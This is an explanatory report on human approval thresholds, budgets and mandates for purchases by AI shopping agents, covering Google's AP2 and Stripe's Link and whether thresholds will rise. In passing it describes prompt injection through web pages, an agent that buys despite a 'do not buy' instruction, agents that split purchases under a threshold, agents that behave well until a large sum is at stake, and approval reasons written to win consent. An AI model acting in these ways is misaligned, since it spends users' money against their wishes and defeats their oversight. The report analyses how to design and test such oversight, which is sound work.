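# Human approval thresholds for purchases by AI agents, and whether they rise

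## What an approval threshold is and how an agent's purchase passes through it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions on a person's behalf instead of only answering questions. Some agents now shop for people by searching for products, filling a cart and paying. A common way to control their spending is to let them buy freely up to a set amount, called the approval threshold, and require a person to approve anything larger. With a threshold of zero, a person approves every purchase. Many people expect thresholds to rise as agents become more useful and their makers compete for users. If they are right, agents will spend more of people's money without anyone checking the purchases first.

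Suppose a user has set a threshold of $50 and a budget of $500 a month, and tells a shopping agent to buy a coffee grinder for less than $100. The agent searches several shops, puts an $80 grinder in a cart and asks to pay. Software separate from the language model then checks whether the user allows this shop, whether $80 would take the month's spending past $500, and whether $80 is more than $50. This software may be run by the agent's maker, a wallet app or the bank that issued the card. Because $80 is over the threshold, the payment stops, and the user's phone shows the shop, the item and the full price. If the user approves, the wallet releases a payment credential (often a one-time code that stands in for the card number), the shop charges it, and the month's total goes up by $80. If the user refuses, no money moves. Had the grinder cost $45, the agent would have bought it without asking,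 and the user would have found out from the receipt.

*Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026), a reference article for the advertising trade, divides every threshold into three parts: a measure, a limit and an escalation path. For the grinder, the measure is the price of one purchase, the limit is $50, and the path runs to the user's phone. The path must also include a rule for what happens if nobody answers. Rijo's example comes from the Ad Context Protocol, an open standard for agents that buy advertising. An agent with authority to spend $20,000 per transaction proposes a $25,000 purchase of television advertising. A second program flags the excess and a human reviews the purchase. The reviewer can attach conditions as well as approve or reject, and in this case approves the purchase on condition that the seller reports delivery every week.

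### Four controls that people confuse

A threshold is only one of the limits that a user can put on an agent, and product pages often run them together.

| Control | What it does | Who sets it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold | Sends any purchase above a set amount to a person | The user or employer, under any ceiling that the platform imposes | The person who set it |
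| Budget | Caps the total that the agent may spend in a period or on a task, whatever the size of each purchase | The user or employer, under any ceiling that the platform imposes | The person who set it |
| Merchant and category limits | Block certain shops or kinds of goods at any price | The user or employer; platforms and card issuers add their own | Whoever set the limit |
| After-the-fact review | Finds bad purchases on a receipt or statement, once the money has gone | The user or employer decides how often to look; law and card-network rules fix what a dispute can recover | Legislators and card networks, for the dispute rules |

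The agent does not appear in the last two columns, and it shouldn't. The Ad Context Protocol's documentation, which Rijo quotes, says of its spending boundary, "The agent cannot change it."

People easily mistake a budget for approval of each choice an agent makes within it. *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that someone who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000 has approved only the total. The agent could book a nonrefundable fare and stay within the limit. The standard that PYMNTS describes addresses this by recording the terms an agent accepts and halting higher-risk choices until a person approves them. The Ad Context Protocol similarly does not allow human review to be switched off for plans that involve housing, lending, employment or pharmaceutical advertising, however small the sums.

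### Why the limit has to sit outside the model

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 "but do not buy it". The agent buys it. The shop has done nothing wrong, since the user connected the account weeks earlier and the agent still holds a valid access token, which permits checkout. The instruction not to buy is only in the agent provider's system, where the shop can't see it.

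A model processes an instruction in its prompt as text, alongside every web page it reads while shopping. It may misread the instruction or lose track of it. An attacker can also plant text on a page that the model then follows as if the user had written it, which is called prompt injection. The *Security and Privacy Considerations* for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 therefore runs all checks in ordinary deterministic code, which gives the same answer each time, however persuasive the text. For example, if a card issuer declines every charge above $50, an agent can't make an $80 purchase on that card, whatever its reasons.

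Such a limit lets an issuer enforce an amount, a payee or a date, but the issuer can't tell whether the $45 grinder is any good or whether the user wanted a grinder at all. The AP2 designers accept that a manipulated agent may still choose badly, and that the enforced limits only cap how much the bad choice can cost.

### Three ways to give consent

Under per-purchase approval, a person approves every purchase, so the threshold is zero. Stripe's Link wallet, for example, has agents send the user a "spend request" each time. Under standing authority, the user gives permission in advance for purchases that meet stated conditions, and the agent needs no further approval. A free budget is looser still, since the user hands over something like a prepaid card with $500 on it and the agent spends as it sees fit until the money runs out. A threshold above zero, such as $50, combines the first two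 arrangements. The agent has standing authority up to that amount and needs approval for each purchase above it.

AP2 is the clearest public account of how to put the first two into practice. Google announced it in September 2025, and further work on the specification now takes place in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines consent in terms of mandates, which are digital records with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later alteration. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the wallet or bank that supplies the payment credential, and to the card network and payment processor.

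When the user is present, the agent builds the cart and passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen with no language model behind it. The user checks the final cart there and confirms it, perhaps with a fingerprint. The signature produces "closed" mandates that cover only that purchase. When the user will be away, the trusted surface shows conditions instead of a cart, and the user signs "open" mandates. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, these can include a range for the amount, a list of shops, a list of acceptable items, a time window, and a budget for repeated purchases. Later the agent finds a cart that fits, closes the mandates with its own key (a secret code for signing), and sends both versions. The shop checks the items against the conditions, and the wallet or bank checks the payment.

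AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which a user authorizes an agent in advance to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. Its sample code sets narrower conditions, permitting one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one shop, for at most $200, within one hour, and the agent buys them for $199. If a shop or bank cannot check a condition, it must treat that condition as failed. It can then ask the user to approve the final cart, so that the user approves that specific purchase instead of relying on the standing authority.

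These records tie the signed conditions to the agent's key, and that key to the exact cart the shop signed, so in a dispute anyone with the full set can confirm that the $199 sneakers met the $200 limit. The mandates cannot establish whether the conditions captured what the user meant, because the agent drafts them and the specification leaves open how it works out the user's wishes. In one permitted arrangement, the agent provider's key signs instead of the user's, so the shop relies on the provider to have obtained consent honestly. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, which proposes a rival standard, says that AP2 records neither who approved the agent's instructions nor the reasoning behind a purchase. Version 0.2 partly addresses the first complaint, because the signed conditions travel with the payment, but it still does not record the reasoning.

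The mandates also don't decide who pays when a purchase is disputed. AP2 leaves dispute resolution outside its scope and aims only to supply evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that US law limits what a consumer can lose to unauthorized payments, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card if the consumer reports them in time. Banks usually cover the rest and may pass the loss to the merchant, unless the merchant can prove that the customer authorized the payment. The hard question is whether an agent acted within its authority, and the same paper noted in October 2025 that no court had yet applied the common law of agency to an autonomous AI system. A signed mandate could hurt the user, because if an agent buys the wrong sneakers for $150 and the purchase fits the signed conditions, the shop has proof of authorization.

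The industry is still arguing over who should bear the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that Visa requires agent platforms to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records, but a platform that does all this can still face a customer's claim that its agent exceeded its authority. A New York enforcement attorney thinks AI providers should bear the loss, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a shared record of what a consumer authorized, which shops and banks could look up before and after a payment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products but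 only 37% would let it authorize payments, which may explain some of the caution.

### A month with a $50 threshold and a $500 budget

Take the user with the coffee grinder through a whole month. The agent wants to make the purchases below, in this order.

| Purchase | Price | Does a person see it first? | Month's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer ink | $32 | No | $32 |
| Coffee grinder | $80 | Yes, and approves | $112 |
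| Phone charger | $50 | No; $50 is not above the threshold | $162 |
| Office paper, in three orders | 3 × $40 | No | $282 |
| Suitcase | $140 | Yes, and approves | $422 |
| Desk lamp | $38 | No | $460 |
| Books | $45 | The budget blocks it, since the total would reach $505 | $460 |

A single $120 order for the paper would have sent an approval request to the user's phone. The agent instead placed three $40 orders, each below the threshold, so no request went out. This is a split purchase, meaning one purchase divided into several that each fall below the threshold. The agent need not intend to evade the threshold. It might have ordered from three listings because each had limited stock. The threshold fails either way because it applies to each payment separately.

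Splitting a purchase does not get around a budget, since three payments of $40 use up as much of it as one payment of $120. Under AP2, whoever checks the budget must keep a running total and refuse any payment that would take it over the budget. A mandate for a single task also resists splitting, because the specification does not let an agent spread one list of items over several checkouts. But a user could sign a mandate for repeated purchases that caps each payment at $50, allows any number of payments on demand and sets no total. Any purchase split into payments of $50 or less would then pass.

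Running totals can also go wrong when a user changes a limit. Dakota, a payments company whose customers set spending mandates for agents, once required users to cancel a mandate and create a new one to change its limit. The new mandate's total started from zero, which gave the agent a fresh budget. Dakota now carries the total over, so if an agent has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit and its user raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left.

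Without a budget, the $50 threshold does not limit total spending. An agent that makes 20 purchases of $50 a day spends $1,000 a day, or $30,000 in a 30-day month, and never triggers an approval request. The same agent would use up the $500 budget halfway through the first day. The most an agent can spend without approval in a period is the threshold times the number of purchases, or the budget if that is smaller.

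### What the threshold does for safety

The threshold matters for safety as well as convenience because it limits how much an agent can spend in one purchase before a person has a chance to stop it. The agent may misread a request, follow instructions planted by an attacker or pursue something its user never wanted. Reviewing purchases afterwards may recover some of the money. How often the limit matters depends on the agent's error rate, which is the share of its purchases that its user would have refused on a careful look.

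How well a threshold protects the user depends partly on the reviewer. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of bad requests they stop, and a user who taps "approve" without reading has a catch rate near zero, whatever the threshold. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's care as requests pile up and nearly all prove harmless. One cause is habituation, a weaker response to a signal after repeated exposure. Software makers most often respond with auto-approval, a setting or system that lets an agent act without asking a person. Any threshold above zero already auto-approves small purchases, and raising it extends auto-approval to larger ones.

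A lower threshold gives the reviewer more chances to catch a mistake, but each review may be less useful. A sensible threshold balances the losses that review would prevent against the time and attention it takes. In the example month, the user would have received eight requests with a threshold of zero, three of them for office paper. At $50, the user received two, and the agent spent $240 without review. At $150, the user would have received none, and the agent would have spent the whole $460 before anyone looked.

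## The argument that thresholds will rise

The case for expecting higher thresholds begins with a comparison of costs. A review takes someone's time and holds up the purchase, and it pays off only when it stops a bad one. If a bad purchase wastes its whole price, a review saves, on average:

catch rate × error rate × price

Reviewing pays when that saving exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time plus the cost of delay, such as a discount that expires while the request waits. The sensible threshold is the price at which saving and cost are equal:

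threshold = (cost of time + cost of delay) ÷ (catch rate × error rate)

The table uses illustrative figures to show how the formula behaves.

| Situation | Cost of a review | Error rate | Catch rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 | 1% | 50% | $400 |
| Better agent | $2 | 0.2% | 50% | $2,000 |
| Costlier delay | $4 | 1% | 50% | $800 |
| Tired reviewer | $2 | 1% | 25% | $800 |

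At the starting point, reviewing a $400 purchase prevents an average loss of 50% × 1% × $400, or $2, which equals the cost of the review. An agent that makes a fifth as many mistakes justifies a threshold five times as high. Delay probably does more harm as agents become more useful, because an agent halfway through a long overnight job sits idle until its user wakes up.

Reviewer fatigue also raises the threshold. A tired reviewer who stops a quarter of bad purchases prevents half as much loss per review as someone who stops half of them, so the formula gives a higher threshold and the tired reviewer is asked less often. Even a user who measured everything honestly and applied the formula correctly would keep raising the limit for as long as agents improved.

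The formula also gives the error rate that a threshold implies. If a review costs $2 and catches half of errors, the $50 threshold in the coffee grinder example makes sense only if the agent gets 8% of its purchases wrong. A user who believes the error rate is nearer 1% must be getting something else from the approval requests, perhaps just the comfort of knowing where the money goes.

### What the simple version leaves out

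The loss from a bad purchase often differs from its price. If a shop refunds 80% of the price of returned goods, the buyer loses only 20%, and the starting threshold rises from $400 to $2,000. A nonrefundable flight booked for the wrong date can cost more than its fare, because the traveller still has to pay to get there.

Mistakes can also build on each other, as when an agent books a flight for the wrong week and then a hotel to match. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a version of the calculation in which each unreviewed action makes later errors more harmful. Otherwise, the best policy would be to review everything or nothing, depending on whether the expected harm of an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it. The compounding harm makes some review worthwhile even for a low-stakes agent. In the book's example, the expected harm per action is only a third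 of the review cost, but a person should still review about a fifth of the actions.

An experiment on approval prompts gives a rough check on the numbers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's proposed actions in email, document and procurement tasks. Half of the proposals broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt stopped 45% of these and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. Volunteers whose screen also described the combined effect of the action and the steps before it stopped 76% and took a median of 33 seconds.

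For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, those seconds are worth 14 cents and 28 cents. Counting only that time, the thresholds at a 1% error rate would be just $30 and $36 or so, so most of the illustrative $2 must come from delay and the nuisance of being interrupted. The volunteers also had more reason to look closely than most shoppers do, since every second request was bad.

In the same experiment, volunteers with the conventional prompt also turned down 8% of the legitimate requests. At a 1% error rate, these reviews do more harm than good, whatever the purchase price, if each wrong refusal costs the user more than about 5% of that price in a lost deal or the trouble of ordering again. Wrong refusals push thresholds up further, although a user reviewing their own shopping should refuse fewer legitimate purchases than a stranger would.

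### How often an agent should ask

Researchers who study interruptions have reached a similar result by measuring time instead of money. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, begins with observations of eight people supervising commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, the participants went back through the agent's steps to find the first mistake, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything after it.

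The model finds the checkpoints that minimise the total time spent checking work and fixing errors. An extra check adds the seconds that the person needs to confirm the work so far, but it leaves the person fewer steps to search and the agent less to redo if something has gone wrong. The model weights these times by the chance that the first error occurs at each step, then works backwards from the end of the task to find the fastest schedule.

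In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 (81%) preferred them. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the agent's error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

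In a simulation of a 16-step task with the same model, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% or fewer of its steps right. At 99% accuracy, one check at the end is enough. Slower confirmations also push the checks further apart. Greater reliability and a greater burden of asking therefore reduce the number of requests in the simulation, just as they raise the threshold in the formula.

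The model assumes that human checks are always correct, so it leaves out errors caused by reviewer fatigue. It also accounts only for time, so a 99% accurate agent gets a single check at the end whether it is cropping a photo or buying a car. For a purchase, that check may come after the agent has spent the money. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. A threshold set this way would not change as agents improved.

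### When the number of requests changes the reviewer

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but the catch rate depends on the threshold, because a lower threshold sends the reviewer more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. When this reviewer received 64% of a set of 125 coding-agent actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when the reviewer received all of them.

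Turan assumed that fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people, so the simulation shows only that asking for approval more often can make things worse if reviewers tire in roughly this way. If a review costs $2 and the error rate is 1%, putting the curve into the formula gives a sensible threshold of $200 for a fresh reviewer, $400 by the fiftieth request and $1,000 from the sixty-fifth onward. On this account, someone who gets many requests would be safer with a higher threshold.

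Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worry in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users will check agents less closely over time. They build on Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less ready that operator is to step in. They add a feedback loop through training, in which a tired user approves quickly and the developer records the approval as a success and trains on it. The next version then produces more confident summaries and simpler plans, which are easier to approve without thinking, so the user looks even less closely. This happens, even if no developer intends it, whenever a company optimises for approvals and users approve without checking.

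They present the loop as a possibility and offer evidence only for its separate links. Users prefer and trust flattering chatbots, for example, and people accept automated suggestions that are wrong. Reviewers of agent-written code also approve more and scrutinise less over time, according to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026). One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission partway through a plan the person may not have followed.

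The loop matters for thresholds because the formula uses catch rate × error rate, which is the share of purchases that reviewers rightly refuse. If that share falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, the formula raises the threshold from $400 to $2,000, whether the agent now makes a fifth as many mistakes or the reviewer now catches a fifth as many. The extra unreviewed purchases are safer only if the agent improved, and a company that watches just its refusal rate can't tell whether it did.

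Companies can test reviewers by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many they stop, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends both this test and a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed that load, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Companies can also relieve tired reviewers by raising the threshold, which is usually the cheapest option.

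It is harder to say whether the process reinforces itself. A higher threshold means fewer requests, which should leave the reviewer less tired. It also gives the reviewer less practice, which Turan's simulation doesn't model. I expect the reduced fatigue to matter more for someone who gets hundreds of requests a day, and the lost practice to matter more for someone who gets two a month.

### What competition adds

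Even if a company had no competitors, the threshold that makes sense for its users would rise as its agent improved. A further claim is that competition will lead companies to set thresholds higher than their users' interests justify. This assumes that users prefer the assistant that interrupts them less, that sellers earn more when more purchases go through, and that the company setting the limit may not bear the loss when a purchase goes wrong.

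Suppose a firm earns a 2% commission, one in ten approval requests goes unanswered and loses the sale, and the firm bears a quarter of the losses from bad purchases. The error rate is 1% and the catch rate 50%, as before. On a $1,000 purchase, asking costs the firm an average of $2 in commission and saves it $1.25 in losses. Both amounts are proportional to the price, so the firm does better by never asking, at any price. If it bore the whole loss, asking would save it $5, and since the user's time costs it nothing, it would want to ask about every purchase.

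Users can usually choose their own threshold, but the firm chooses the default, the ceiling and how easy the setting is to find. If one firm loosens these, a stricter rival risks losing its impatient customers, even if both firms would have preferred strict limits. In 2026, several companies released competing assistants that shop, so the conditions for a race to loosen limits now exist.

The evidence that users want fewer interruptions is mixed. Most participants in the CHI experiment chose more checks over fewer, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. But the simulated shopping agent got each of its eight steps right only 87.5% of the time, so it finished about a third of its tasks without a mistake. People may feel differently about an agent that almost never makes mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues point to early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them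 relying too heavily on automation.

### Why limits might stay where they are

Liability is the strongest objection, because the argument assumes that someone other than the firm pays for bad purchases. A firm that had to refund every bad purchase would lose money by hiding the approval screen. Who pays depends on the law, the card network's rules and the wallet's terms, and the industry has not settled the question. Shifting losses away from users also gives them less reason to review purchases. If the law caps a shopper's loss at $50, reviewing a purchase saves the shopper at most 25 cents, on average, at the illustrative rates, so the shopper has little reason to spend $2 worth of effort on it. The firm would then have to guard against bad purchases itself.

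Concern for reputation also lowers thresholds, even where no law applies. If each bad purchase costs a firm $300 in lost goodwill on top of the refund, the $400 threshold falls to $100. At $400 of lost goodwill, it falls to zero. A large firm also makes many errors, since a 1% error rate on a million daily purchases means 10,000 unhappy customers a day. But a firm loses goodwill only when customers notice a bad purchase, and most people don't read a receipt for a $38 lamp very carefully.

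Regulators already require people to have some control over agents, though the rules leave plenty of leeway. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight only for systems the act classes as high-risk. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to set checkpoints for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has specified. A strict reader could count a $10 payment as irreversible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes firmer controls, under which a flood of approval requests would narrow the agent's scope or bring in a second approver, and a named person would be responsible for each approval.

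Expert guidance also gives companies a defensible reason to raise limits. Specialists from companies, governments and universities who met in Singapore in May 2026 recommended that developers relax approval requirements for agents with a record of reliability. Microsoft told the US standards agency NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for approval. Anthropic and Perplexity told the same agency that approval fatigue is a central weakness of asking too often. A regulator who accepts this reasoning will find it hard to insist on a low threshold for routine shopping.

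Distrust may keep thresholds low for a while, since only 37% of consumers in the survey that PYMNTS reported would let an agent authorise payments. One participant in the CHI study compared an agent to a new employee, whose work you check at every stage until you have seen several jobs done properly. On that view, distrust delays the rise in thresholds and then fades. It can also fade for tasks that agents still do badly. Participants considered filling a shopping cart trivial and wanted few checks on it, although agents often got it wrong.

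Some increases may only reflect inflation. At 3% a year, prices rise 34% in a decade, so a $50 limit that becomes $67 has not risen in real terms. A limit that stays at $50 has fallen by about a quarter in real terms.

Finally, price may stop being the main test. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) sets out the principle that review should go where it improves results most and away from work the agent already does well. A firm that followed it might stop requiring approval for a $900 laptop from a familiar shop and start requiring it for a $30 payment to an unknown one. The dollar threshold would rise while the number of approval requests stayed the same.

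### Why a clean record proves little

Every version of the argument depends on knowing the error rate, and the most obvious evidence is a run of purchases without a mistake. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct purchases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n when p is small. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) applies the same rule to tests of agents that operate computer networks, where showing that the rate of damage is below 1% takes a few hundred runs without damage.

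We can calculate a threshold from the bound. The table again assumes a $2 review and a 50% catch rate, for the earlier household, which made eight purchases a month.

| Clean purchases | Upper bound on the error rate | Threshold the record supports | Time for the household to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.75% | $107 | 10 months |
| 300 | 1% | $400 | About 3 years |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | $2,000 | Almost 16 years |

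No household can gather this evidence alone, so users rely on companies that pool data from millions of purchases. A purchase counts as error-free only if someone has checked it carefully, since a million purchases without complaints may still include many that were overpriced.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each, buying data from simulated sellers, some of whom tried to cheat. Three of the best current models, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, made no payment or budget errors. By the 3/n rule, that puts their error rates below about 3.75%, low enough to support a threshold of about $107. But the purchases were very small, often a tenth of a cent, and Chen, Hsieh and Fu work for BlockRun, which sells access to the models they tested.

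The 3/n bound also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every purchase. The same benchmark shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks that tested whether it could stay within a budget, which by the rule puts its failure rate below about 11%, but it failed 73% of the time on the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers.

Errors can also cluster in high-stakes purchases. An attacker who has found a way to plant instructions in an agent has good reason to save it for the $2,000 purchase, and an agent pursuing aims of its own might behave well until the sum was worth taking. In either case, 1,500 clean purchases under $50 are almost no evidence of how the first large one will go. The threshold makes this worse because a person has been checking the large purchases, so nobody has seen how the agent handles them on its own.

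Statisticians who work on testing AI systems run into the same limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance of a new kind of failure by assuming that test cases are independent draws from one distribution. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. Given 40 failed attempts, ten at each of four stages, they asked how many attempts could be allowed in real use while keeping the risk of success under 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start but 10 if the agent keeps its progress, and the test record doesn't show which assumption is right.

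They also give an example in which one hidden factor determines whether every attempt in a run succeeds. If that factor is present in 10% of runs, each of two steps succeeds 10% of the time when tested separately. A tester who assumed the steps were independent would expect both to succeed in 1% of runs, but both actually succeed in 10%. A compromised shopping agent is such a factor, since one planted instruction can spoil every later purchase.

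### What builds up below the threshold

The formula applies to each purchase separately, so it doesn't account for total spending. At a $400 threshold, an agent that makes 20 purchases a day can spend up to $8,000 a day without approval, compared with $1,000 at a $50 threshold. At a 1% error rate, the average loss on $8,000 is a seemingly tolerable $80, but if the errors share a cause, such as a hijacked account, the whole $8,000 can be lost in a single day.

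A threshold also misses small repeated errors. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, sellers sometimes asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, and the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. No single charge would have triggered an approval request at any ordinary threshold. A seller who knows that most users set their threshold at $400 can charge $399, so the error rate just under the limit may be higher than the average error rate used to set it.

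A budget caps an agent's total spending, so a rise in the approval threshold matters much more when the budget also rises or when there is no budget.

### What each case has to show

A threshold counts as rising if it grows faster than prices, or if a product moves from per-purchase approval to standing authority, which lifts the threshold above zero. A rise supports the cost comparison if it follows a fall in measured errors, and the claim about competition if it comes just after a rival's increase, with no new evidence on errors.

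| Case | What would support the argument | What would undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets and consumer assistants that shop | Makers raise defaults or ceilings, or replace per-purchase approval with standing authority, especially after a rival does | Makers keep asking about every purchase while agents improve and rivals compete |
| Company agents with budgets | Employers raise thresholds and budgets together as records lengthen | Employers raise thresholds but hold budgets fixed, so total exposure stays the same |
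| Permission prompts in coding agents | Auto-approval covers a growing share of actions, since these prompts have no price | Experienced users return to approving more actions themselves |
| Browser warnings, login prompts and security alerts | Catch rates fall as requests pile up, and designers respond by asking less | Better design restores the catch rate without fewer requests |
| Expense reports and government purchase cards | Limits outpace inflation even though the body that sets them bears the losses and has no rivals to fear | Limits only keep up with prices, or fall after scandals |
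| Card payments without a PIN or code | Limits outpace inflation while fraud stays low | Regulators or banks hold limits down despite low fraud and pressure from shops |

Agents that spend money are new, so a limit that has not changed in six months is weak evidence against the argument. Twenty years without a change, while the errors the limit guards against became rarer, is much stronger evidence.

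## Stripe's Link wallet: approval of every purchase, with budgets planned

Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe, stores a person's cards and bank accounts. Since April 29, 2026, it has also let AI agents pay from them. Its approval threshold is zero, so a person approves every purchase. Stripe said at launch that it planned to loosen this rule, and since then agents have improved and many more have started using Link.

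### From request to payment

Stripe's developer guide *Enable agents to spend* uses the purchase of a $35 book as its example. The agent works out how the shop takes payment, then sends Link a "spend request" with the amount, the shop's name and web page, and a written reason of at least 100 characters. It can add a list of items, with pictures, and separate lines for tax and shipping. The customer has 30 minutes to approve or refuse. Link accepts only a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey (a login key stored on the customer's device), so that only a human can approve.

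After approval, the agent collects a single-use credential. For an ordinary card form, this is a new card number, which expires 12 hours after the request in the guide's sample. Some shops that use Stripe's checkout instead accept a token that completes the whole payment step, including addresses. The agent never sees the customer's own card number.

Some checkouts show the shipping cost or tax only after the buyer has entered a card number. If the total then exceeds the approved amount, even by $2 for shipping, the agent has to send the new total and the customer has to approve it with another fingerprint.

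The guide's sample code has the agent check for an answer every two seconds, up to 300 times, so it stops waiting after ten minutes, although the customer has thirty minutes to answer. If the customer is asleep, the request expires and the agent buys nothing. Delay therefore counts heavily in the cost comparison, because a late answer can lose the purchase.

Stripe's *Pay machine-payment businesses* also requires the customer's approval and a 100-character reason when an agent pays another program directly, for example to buy data. A threshold of zero makes little sense for such payments, because they can be as small as a tenth of a cent, as in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, and even 14 cents' worth of the customer's time is worth about 140 times that.

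Requiring approval for every purchase helps with repeat charges, which ordinary thresholds miss. On Link, the first credential works only once, so a second payment needs a second request, which gives the customer a chance to notice the repeat.

### What an approver can learn from the agent's reason

The customer decides largely based on text that the agent wrote. In the guide's example, the first sentence of the reason names the book and the shop. The second says that the customer "initiated this purchase through the shopping assistant", which takes the text past 100 characters but would fit almost any purchase and doesn't explain why the agent chose this book.

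The agent's stated reason for a purchase is most useful when it conflicts with something the customer already knows. A customer who asked for running shoes will notice a request for a suitcase. The reason is much less useful when the agent has misunderstood the product. An agent that mistakes a blade grinder for a burr grinder will probably write "burr grinder" in the reason, and the customer will approve an incorrect description. If an attacker controls the agent, the reason will be whatever is most likely to win approval.

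Suppose 1% of requests are bad, and 98% of the good ones come with a reason that looks fine. If only 40% of the bad ones do, a request whose reason looks fine has a 0.4% chance of being bad, so the customer learns something by reading the reason. If an attacker raises that 40% to 98%, the chance stays at 1% and the customer learns nothing by reading the reason.

Other parts of the request are more reliable. Link approves the payment only up to the stated amount. When the agent pays with a token, Link identifies the seller itself, but when the agent pays with a card number, the agent supplies the seller's name and web address. The agent supplies the list of items in both cases. Under AP2, by contrast, the customer confirms a cart that the shop has signed. Stripe could probably do something similar at shops that use its checkout, where it handles the payment form, but the guide describes no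 such check.

The wording matters because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped far more bad actions when the screen described those actions more fully. On Link, the agent seeking approval also writes the description. If agent makers train on approvals, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, the reasons agents give will become more persuasive whether or not the purchases get better.

Link describes a customer's approval as covering only the proposed amount, and holds the customer responsible even if the agent buys a different product from the one it first showed them.

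### Limits on purchases that the customer has approved

Link also limits spending per transaction, per day and per thirty days. An agent can check how much of each limit remains before it sends a request. Stripe recommends this so that customers don't approve payments that would then fail. Any of the limits can be set to unlimited.

The daily and thirty-day limits are budgets. The per-transaction limit isn't an approval threshold, because it blocks any larger purchase, even one a person has approved. According to Link, a customer's limit may depend on their purchase behavior and on the agent, and the customer can't raise it. Stripe may therefore be setting higher limits for customers and agents with good records, although it doesn't explain how it uses those records.

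The cap on what a customer can approve seems to have risen. In May 2026, Stripe's instructions for the command-line tool that agents use (*link-cli*) capped each request at $500. The current guide mentions no fixed cap. Faisal's *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (2026) reports Stripe figures for Black Friday that include retail purchases by agents of more than $10,000. Those figures combine Stripe's data with Link's, so the purchases may not have gone through Link. If any did, the cap for at least some customers rose twentyfold in about six months.

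In May, a customer who approved a request without reading it could lose at most $500. If the limit now reaches $10,000 for some customers, they could lose up to twenty times as much this way, even though every purchase still needs their approval.

### Planned budgets and the released product

Dan Hill, then Link's product manager, wrote in the launch announcement, *Giving agents the ability to pay*, that for now the person had to review each request. Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could act without further approval, which this report calls budgets and standing authority.

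An unreleased Stripe setup screen that leaked in August 2026 offered an agent budget, recurring purchases and advance approvals. The screen matches the plan Hill described and suggests that Stripe had started designing the controls, but companies often change or drop such designs before release.

The products Stripe released kept the original rule. When Meta's assistant Muse adopted Link in September, Stripe announced that consumers would approve each purchase's total in the chat. Muse, Grok Bot and other assistants use the same wallet.

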